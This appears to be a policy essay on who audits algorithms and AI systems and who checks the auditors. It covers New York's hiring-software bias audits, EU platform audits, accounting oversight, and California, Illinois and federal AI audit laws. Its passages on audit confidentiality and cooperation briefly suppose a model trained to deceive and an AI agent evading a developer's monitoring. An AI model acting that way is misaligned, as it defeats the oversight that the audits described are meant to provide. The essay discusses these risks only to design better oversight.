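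The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of that group the software selects divided by the share it selects of the most-selected group. Suppose the software selects 80 of 200 white applicants (40 per cent), 27 of 75 Asian applicants (36 per cent) and 30 of 100 Black applicants (30 per cent). The impact ratios are 1, 0.9 and 0.75. The ratio for Black applicants is below 0.8, which is a sign of possible discrimination under the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

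Some tools give applicants a score instead of selecting them. The auditor then counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the posted audit will show an impact ratio of 1, meaning no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43.

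The law sets no passing score for an audit. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance says employers need not act on the results. The law relies instead on publicity. Applicants could avoid employers with poor results, and a bad ratio might attract the attention of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

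An employer also decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers an employer that relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties. An employer that interviews whoever scores highest needs an audit. Another doesn't need one if it says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that description.

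### What researchers found when they looked

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as job applicants might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

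The others did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such software, may have decided that the rules don't cover theirs, or may have posted an audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether somebody is breaking a rule. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, though nobody can say whether this made hiring there fairer. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates and may not represent other employers, such as those that hire warehouse staff.

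The audits that the students did find looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

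Withholding a bad audit can be a rational choice for an employer. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation is at most $547,500 a year, and the employer pays it only if the city notices. A published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports from the law's first 16 months, which contained 116 separate audits. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit that covers every group and combination lists 23 ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent, which helps explain the difference from the nine in 386.

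Even a good ratio could mislead, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. The group's selection rate then lies between these limits:

lowest = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

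In the opening example, the software selected 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.84. Suppose another 200 applicants had not stated their sex. If all were women the software rejected, the women's rate would be 420/1,200, or 35 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. If all were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.03. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

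Other audits revealed almost nothing about the software. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the scores with a random number function. The law also lets employers pool data, so an employer may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Employers often overwrote last year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one.

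### When the city checked, and when the state checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone whether the employer should have audited it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department.

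The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to handle complaints better and, where appropriate, to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

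The agency has since become more formidable. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and that in September it reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. It has also warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as one of the rules it can enforce. But the cases WilmerHale describes are about pay, and it is not yet clear whether the new division will look at hiring software.

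Other states have not copied the audits. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about such tools but not to test them for bias, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It does let evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases, which could weaken employers' reason not to test. New York employers face a harder choice because the state amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on discriminatory effects alone, just as the federal government was abandoning such claims. A low impact ratio may now carry less legal risk with federal agencies, but it can still support a case under state law.

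### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids one of New York's problems, because the European Commission designates the very large platforms and search engines that must each hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations on matters ranging from illegal content to disinformation. Some concern users' control over the algorithms that choose what they see. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines these obligations in the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

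The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", she must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to the text of the law in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. This partly supplies what 28 of the 43 auditors in the survey lacked, although a platform may still reject the recommendations.

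Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, and KPMG counts all but Wikipedia's as negative. In the second round, a year later, the law covered 23 platforms. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Temu and XNXX had not published their reports with the others.

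A negative opinion can mean anything from a few lapses to a general failure, so the large number of them is less damning than it sounds. If a platform had a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of 178 independent obligations, it would meet all of them only about one time in six. To tell how serious the failures were, a reader has to go through the separate conclusions, which depend on how the auditor measured compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the benchmarks that platforms defined for themselves among the useful disclosures in the first reports. The auditors were also supposed to check the platforms' own published figures, for example on content moderation. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on all 19 platforms and found significant problems with these checks.

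The platforms choose and pay these auditors. In the first round KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the work, and many of them already had business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. The most critical report on a social network came from a smaller firm, FTI Consulting, which gave X negative opinions on its management of risks to society, among other things. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) calls FTI the "initial" auditor of X, which has since chosen a different one. X may have had other reasons for the change, but any auditor would notice that it followed a critical report.

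Enforcement has followed in Europe, though not clearly because of the audits. The Commission fined X in late 2025 based on its own legal findings, and it was already investigating some of the areas where FTI found fault. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes how the Commission has been testing the platforms' risk assessments on children's safety and addictive design in 2026. The European Commission (2026) also announced in November a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the law. An audit can still give the Commission leads and a record of what a platform knew, which may matter when it decides whether a breach was negligent.

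A company can go years without fixing a problem its auditor has reported. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. FTI rejected this reasoning. Because the disagreement is partly about policy, it can be settled by the Commission but not by an auditor. The report is public, so everyone can see that the Commission has not yet settled it.

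The Commission began an evaluation of the whole law on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists provisions for particular attention, but the audits are not among them.

### Should the law require audits?

California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries that companies may test their models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. She told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. The auditors in the 2022 survey mostly agreed with her, and about 89 per cent of respondents thought that companies acted on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure.

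Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that organisations that commission an assessment to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to get the support they need for deeper changes. Audits in New York support his first point. Nearly every one that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only race and sex, the categories that the law requires, although age and disability discrimination are long-standing problems in hiring.

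But most of these employers would probably have published nothing without the law, and the minimum they must publish depends on what legislators write. New York's law required a few ratios, and employers published them. The DSA requires an opinion on each obligation, recommendations and a reply from the platform, and 21 of 23 platforms had published their reports by the end of the second round. The EU's advantage probably comes more from designating platforms than from having better auditors, since a designated company can't quietly decide that the rules don't apply to it. New York could get a similar effect by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law.

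The loss of cooperation is harder to measure. Cooperation hardly matters for calculating an impact ratio, which an auditor can do without talking to any engineers. It matters much more for finding out whether a model's training taught it to deceive, because the most useful evidence may be a worry that an engineer mentions over lunch. If the auditor's report goes straight to a regulator, the engineer may answer only the questions asked. But engineers may also be guarded in a voluntary audit, especially if the company decides whom the auditor can interview. A law could require the audit and also protect the people who speak to the auditor, whereas a voluntary agreement can protect them only as long as the company wants it to.

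There is no agreed standard for passing an audit on loss of control, so a law requiring developers to pass one would create demand for certificates that no auditor could honestly sign. The law could instead require developers to give evaluators access and publish the evaluators' findings, including inconclusive ones.

### Public or confidential

Costanza-Chock and colleagues contrast two ways of handling audit results. Food inspectors publish theirs, so diners can avoid a dirty restaurant. The International Air Transport Association keeps its airline safety audits in a database and shows them on request to people it has vetted. Restricting access makes sense if the details could help an attacker, as a full account of how an AI agent evaded a developer's monitoring could. Such an account may also contain trade secrets. Confidentiality can also make companies more candid, since commissioning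 a report is less frightening if nobody can use it in court.

None of this is a good reason to hide an impact ratio, because a rival learns almost nothing from it and nobody can use it to attack the software. Applicants do not get much from it either. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 19 pages searching for an audit report, often without finding one, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. It was researchers who used New York's audits, and a central register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would have helped them a great deal. Scott and Jahangir's outlet has now built a searchable library of the DSA reports.

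Publication also lets other people check the auditor. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the journalist's team shares all its data and code with the target of an investigation, because the target has the strongest reason to find a mistake. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work.

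For dangerous capabilities, a reasonable compromise is to give a regulator the full report and the public the conclusions, the limits on what the auditor saw and a note of anything the company removed. This depends heavily on the regulator reading the report well. New York's department had 32 audits to review and found one problem. The comptroller had the authority to check again, but Wright, Gerchick and their colleagues did not. They could show how little the audits proved only because employers had to post them.

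## Who checks the auditors

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked employers' bias audits, and the state comptroller checked the department. A sceptic could fairly ask who should check the comptroller, and the same question applies to every checker added after that. Each one costs money and brings interests that somebody else would have to watch.

### How other fields stop the regress

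Many professions first check their members through licensing, and an accountant who signs false accounts can lose the right to practise. But a licence is weak evidence that its holder has worked carefully recently. In Gujarat, the auditors who reported false readings all held valid certificates.

Other fields recheck a sample of their auditors' work. Suppose auditors carry out 1,000 audits a year, 100 of which hide a serious fault, and an inspector rechecks 100 audits chosen at random. Her sample will include about ten of the bad audits, and if she recognises a bad audit seven times in ten, she will catch about seven of the 100. Inspections do most of their good by deterrence, because hiding a fault now carries an extra 7 per cent chance of exposure. In the earlier example, the auditor with the $2 million client had a 5 per cent chance of exposure and would report the fault only if that rose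 above 10 per cent. Inspections would raise it to about 12 per cent, so she would report the fault.

The inspector must also be able to find faults that the auditor missed. If they both learned the same method and rely on the developer's description of its model, the inspector will probably overlook the same faults.

Courts can hold certifiers liable, though slowly. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming. The fraud came out in 2010, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards some of the women who had sued it. Victims of biased hiring software, unlike these women, often don't know that they have been harmed.

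Rival auditors can also check each other, but a firm that expects its competitors to review it has good reason to go easy on them. Until 2002 large American accounting firms reviewed one another's work. In January of that year, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a clean review.

Publicity lets people with no official role, such as the researchers who read New York's audits, check auditors' work. It probably comes closest to ending the regress of checkers who each need a checker. The last official checker does not need another above her if courts, journalists and legislators can see enough of her work to notice a bad mistake.

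### How the United States inspects its audit firms

After Enron, Congress replaced the accountants' peer reviews of public-company audits with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and rules. Compulsory fees on public companies and brokers fund the board, so no audit firm can cut off its money.

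Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States has to register with the board. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. They review difficult parts of each audit rather than repeating all of it, reading the auditor's working papers and questioning her team to decide whether she had enough evidence for her opinion.

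The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality control confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix the problems but leaves investors less informed. The board can also fine auditors, bar them or cancel a firm's registration.

The effect of inspections has been hard to measure because the law that created the board changed much else at the same time. Some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients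 also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that auditors became more willing to criticise the controls of clients with misstated accounts after inspectors had faulted the auditors' own work on controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits once a company's auditor had become subject to inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. These studies make a fairly good case that inspections improve audits, though neither could directly measure whether an audit was right.

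Inspection has not made bad audits rare. Inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Poorly supported opinions can still be correct, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors look for risky ones.

The board has also failed to keep its own inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the firms it inspects, hired some of the board's former employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then went back over the working papers for those audits. No inspection had found the scheme before someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the scheme and over cheating in training exams.

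The board's position has weakened since 2025. That year the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the board about 9 per cent smaller than the year before, so politicians can still cut the board's funding even though audit firms cannot.

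### A similar board for AI

Researchers have proposed the same arrangement for AI. Raji, Xu and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, wanted an audit oversight board that would accredit auditors and set standards for their conduct. David Manheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argued that fixed auditing standards would go out of date and might do harm, so a permanent body should keep revising the methods. But auditors themselves ranked accreditation low in the 2022 field scan.

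An AI board could copy much of the PCAOB's procedure. Its inspectors could choose a fifth of an evaluator's reports, read her test records and ask why she left some tests out. Repeating the tests would be harder, because a developer may have changed its model several times since the evaluation, whereas a company's invoices from last year still exist. The board would need developers to keep a copy of each model an evaluator had tested, with the software around it, and to let inspectors run it.

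Staffing the board would also be difficult. If only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of the most capable models, the board would have to recruit inspectors from the organisations it inspects. KPMG's case shows the danger of inspectors moving to those organisations too. The board could start with checks that more people are qualified to do, such as whether the evaluator disclosed her conflicts of interest, kept her records and reached conclusions that match them.

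### What the White House Accord leaves out

The Accord of 29 September 2026 contains no such board. National Law Review describes four layers of controls and audits in the one-page document. A company first monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems. An external auditor or evaluator tests the same controls from outside, and an independent committee of the company's directors oversees the reports from both.

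President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no legal force and no penalties. It does not define auditors' qualifications or independence, prescribe methods, or require anyone to publish a report. No government agency selects or approves the auditor. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

In December the administration and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. According to CNA (2026), the companies also have until then to announce a process for putting controls in place on their models, and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check. An auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but she would then be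 auditing rules she had helped to write.

The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The directors would be the final check, but they owe their duties to the company, and the Accord does not say what they must do if an auditor finds something serious.

Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit their work to independent quality review. She also warns against letting a firm assess controls that it helped a company design. This last condition would be easy for anyone to follow.

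### California's register of auditors

California has gone further by regulating the auditors themselves. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in the state without being on it. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

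This definition covers less than it might seem to. An audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. A general study of whether a model deceives its users might not, unless a state law required controls against deception.

To register, an auditor gives the state her contact details, any accreditations, a description of her services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. In the procedure, she must name the standards she applies and explain the basis for any claim that her methods are accurate. She can redact trade secrets. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, although a firm must make sure that the people on an audit are collectively competent. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

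The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. An auditor may not take on an audit if she has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, but a reasonable fee from the company does not count. She may not audit anything that she materially designed or ran for the company. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

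The 12-month bar covers only the period before an audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped an auditor from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The law as passed forbids her to seek, discuss or accept a job there only while she is taking part in the audit, so she could ask for one within days of signing a favourable report. The evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing it would have broken this rule in a covered audit, but she could have complied by waiting until the audit ended.

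The auditor must report the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for each fault where appropriate. The report must also cover whether the company has followed its own safety standards, anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any gaps in the auditor's access. These are good requirements, and the last one would have helped readers of several recent evaluations. But under the law the report goes to the company, and neither the company nor the auditor has to publish it or give it to the state.

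That makes the law hard to enforce. The state may investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint, and can then remove her from the register or refer her to the attorney general. A company has no reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and almost nobody else will see the report. The best hope is the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects if they report her to the authorities. KPMG's scheme came to light in much the same way.

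Auditors must keep their documents for ten years, so inspectors would have ample records to examine, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The PCAOB, which oversees a far larger industry, has a budget of about $360 million.

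The law treats licensed accountants differently, counting those who follow their profession's existing rules as meeting its requirements on independence and reports. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants already have a disciplinary system, which most AI evaluators lack, but it does not test anyone's knowledge of AI.

### A credential that no company has to use

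The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state will designate auditors who have shown they can assess the risks of an AI system and choose suitable methods. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. The state must set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

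Each IVO must report every year to the state and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. These reports would give outsiders something to check, but they need not include what the IVO found at any company.

Developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but they have a legal incentive to do so. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the plaintiff. If an auditor warned a lender that its software was misreading foreign names and the lender did nothing, a customer who was refused a loan could try to use the auditor's report as evidence.

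The July version of SB 813, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a seven-member commission, including a workers' representative, to write safety standards. The final law dropped the commission. The state's Government Operations Agency now develops the criteria and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It should consult labour and consumer groups "as appropriate", which is a much weaker position than a seat on a commission.

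Published accounts disagree about when this starts, and Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the register. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs and until 1 December 2027 to open the register of auditors. Both dates are earlier than the laws required. The order does not change the ban on unregistered audits, so registration will be optional for about a year after the register opens.

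### California's November proposal

The same order asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Everything in it is a proposal that the legislature would have to pass. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government licenses private regulators and companies must buy services from one of them. That idea strongly influenced California's system of verifiers.

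The report would make independent testing compulsory for the largest developers. The state would set safety standards and license verifiers, who would turn the standards into tests and assess models throughout their development. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verifiers would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would address the largest gap in AB 1405, because someone other than the company could compare the auditor's conclusions with the evidence behind them.

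CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise. The state would consider having officials assign verifiers to companies, the remedy closest to Gujarat's. The two proposals work better together, because a verifier that fears only losing the company's business will be lenient, while one that fears only the state might fail models to protect its licence. Assignment would also stop companies from looking for the most lenient licensed verifier, another weakness of licensing markets.

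The report deals only with catastrophic risks, so it would add no check on hiring software. Its advisers argue that a system of credentialed auditors will later make it easier to test for other harms. That may be true of the licensing procedure, but expertise in engineered viruses is not much help in finding discrimination.

### Illinois and a federal draft

In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. State officials can see the reports, and companies must publish summaries. The auditor must list any conflicts of interest, explain how she manages them, and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The bill includes little about who is fit to do the audits, whereas California specifies who may do audits but doesn't require any.

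In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, set rules on conflicts of interest, read their results, discipline them and refer violations to the attorney general. Of the American plans, this comes closest to a PCAOB for AI, but the committee's summary does not mention routine visits to inspect how verifiers reached their results.

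### Outside evaluation under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to comply by other means.

Signatories to the code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them internally. They can skip outside evaluation if a model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

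The second exception is reasonable when evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides who counts as qualified. The Commission's AI Office can question that decision, because developers have to send it a report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. So the EU mainly checks the evaluators by checking the companies that hired them. For these models, it has no register of evaluators and no inspector who visits them.

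| Scheme | Status | Is an outside audit compulsory? | Who checks the auditor? | Who receives the full findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No, but six companies have promised one | Nobody outside the company | The company and its board committee |
| AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | No | The state, after a complaint | The company |
| SB 813 | Law; criteria due by May 2027 | No | The state, through designation | Not specified |
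| California's November report | Proposal | Yes, for large developers | The state, through licences | State regulators |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | A federal center, through licences | The federal center |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding law | For signatories, with exceptions | The AI Office, mostly through the developer | The developer; the AI Office gets available reports |

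### When the government does the testing

Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers and tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

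Government testers don't need developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator should have. They are also well placed to recheck a sample of private evaluators' work. But neither institute has had a legal right to enter a company, so both have depended on voluntary agreements, which gives them the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers. The British institute also says it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

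Whether a government can be the final checker depends partly on what else it wants from the industry. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of Claude in public services. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it the additional task of guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but readers would trust it more from an agency with no duty to defend DeepSeek's competitors.

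California has a stake too. Newsom opens his order on AI safety by boasting that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Those companies and their employees pay taxes there, and some of them might leave if a verifier is strict.

The United States has dealt with this conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, leaving a separate regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed it after a fatal ValuJet crash. Separation helps but doesn't guarantee independent scrutiny. The FAA later let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and power to block a release. Legislators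 who take up the idea could bar the regulator from promoting AI and limit how much of its work it delegates to the companies it regulates.

A government with mixed motives can still check auditors usefully if others can check its work. California could put the agency that licenses verifiers outside any department responsible for economic growth, and have the State Auditor review the agency's work, as New York's comptroller did for the city's. The agency could also publish its reasons whenever it suspends or clears a verifier. Having several governments test the same model would be better still, because Britain, for example, gains little by judging an American company's model too favorably unless it also wants that company's investment.

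### The industry's objections

Trade associations opposed earlier versions of both Californian bills. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that SB 813 would add to a patchwork of state rules. It pointed to a plan for verifiers in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers might face technically conflicting "best practices". It also complained that California was negotiating separate audit requirements for chatbots at the same time.

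This is a fair complaint, particularly for a company that sells one product in 50 states. Two auditors who need different test data for the same claim waste money without making anyone safer. SB 813 partly addresses this by letting the agency accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable. States could go further and recognise each other's licences while keeping their own safety limits. The PCAOB already registers foreign auditors under one set of rules. A federal law would solve more of the problem, but Congress has so far left large developers with the voluntary Accord, which allows six companies to adopt six different standards.

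The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to judge audits in medicine, banking and transport. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The final law's working groups may answer part of this objection, but they also give AI companies' engineers a say in the criteria for the auditors who check their companies. Waiting for the standards bodies also has a drawback, since developers are releasing new models every few months.

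Business groups made a different argument against an early version of AB 1405. They said the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and too few people for complex audits. They wanted certified professionals who could be punished for misconduct, and clear standards for judging their reports. The committee's analysts concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of such a framework, not a lack of interest in auditing.

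Taken at face value, the objection supports setting up a register and rules on independence before making audits compulsory, which is roughly the order California has followed. But it can also delay audits indefinitely, because few people will train as AI auditors if no company has to hire one, and companies can then keep citing the shortage. Illinois is requiring audits now and risks some poor ones in the first years. It could limit the damage by having state officials recheck a random sample of the reports, which they already have the right to see.

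Desai warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. An auditor's fixed costs, such as learning how a system works, are not much lower for a small client. Lawmakers can require audits only of large developers, as Illinois does with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. This approach works fairly well for the dangers of the most capable models but badly for discrimination, because a small company can sell hiring software that thousands of employers use.

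## Scrutiny that needs no permission from the company

An outsider may audit a small developer's system without the developer's permission, even if no law requires the developer to hire an auditor. The outsider needs either a record of the system's decisions or an ordinary customer account, and an independent way to tell whether the decisions were right. She chooses the question and the publication date, and she can name the company. But the company can close her account or sue her, and it does not have to give her any internal information.

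### ProPublica and the risk scores

Florida's open-records law let ProPublica's journalists examine scores from Northpointe's COMPAS software without asking the company. COMPAS rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists asked the county sheriff for two years of scores and received them for 18,610 people. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth with public criminal records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They checked 400 random records and found matching errors in just under 4 per cent. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

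| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, the software had given a higher score to 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

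Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing whoever receives it. Among defendants with higher scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. The company declined to share its calculations, calling them proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

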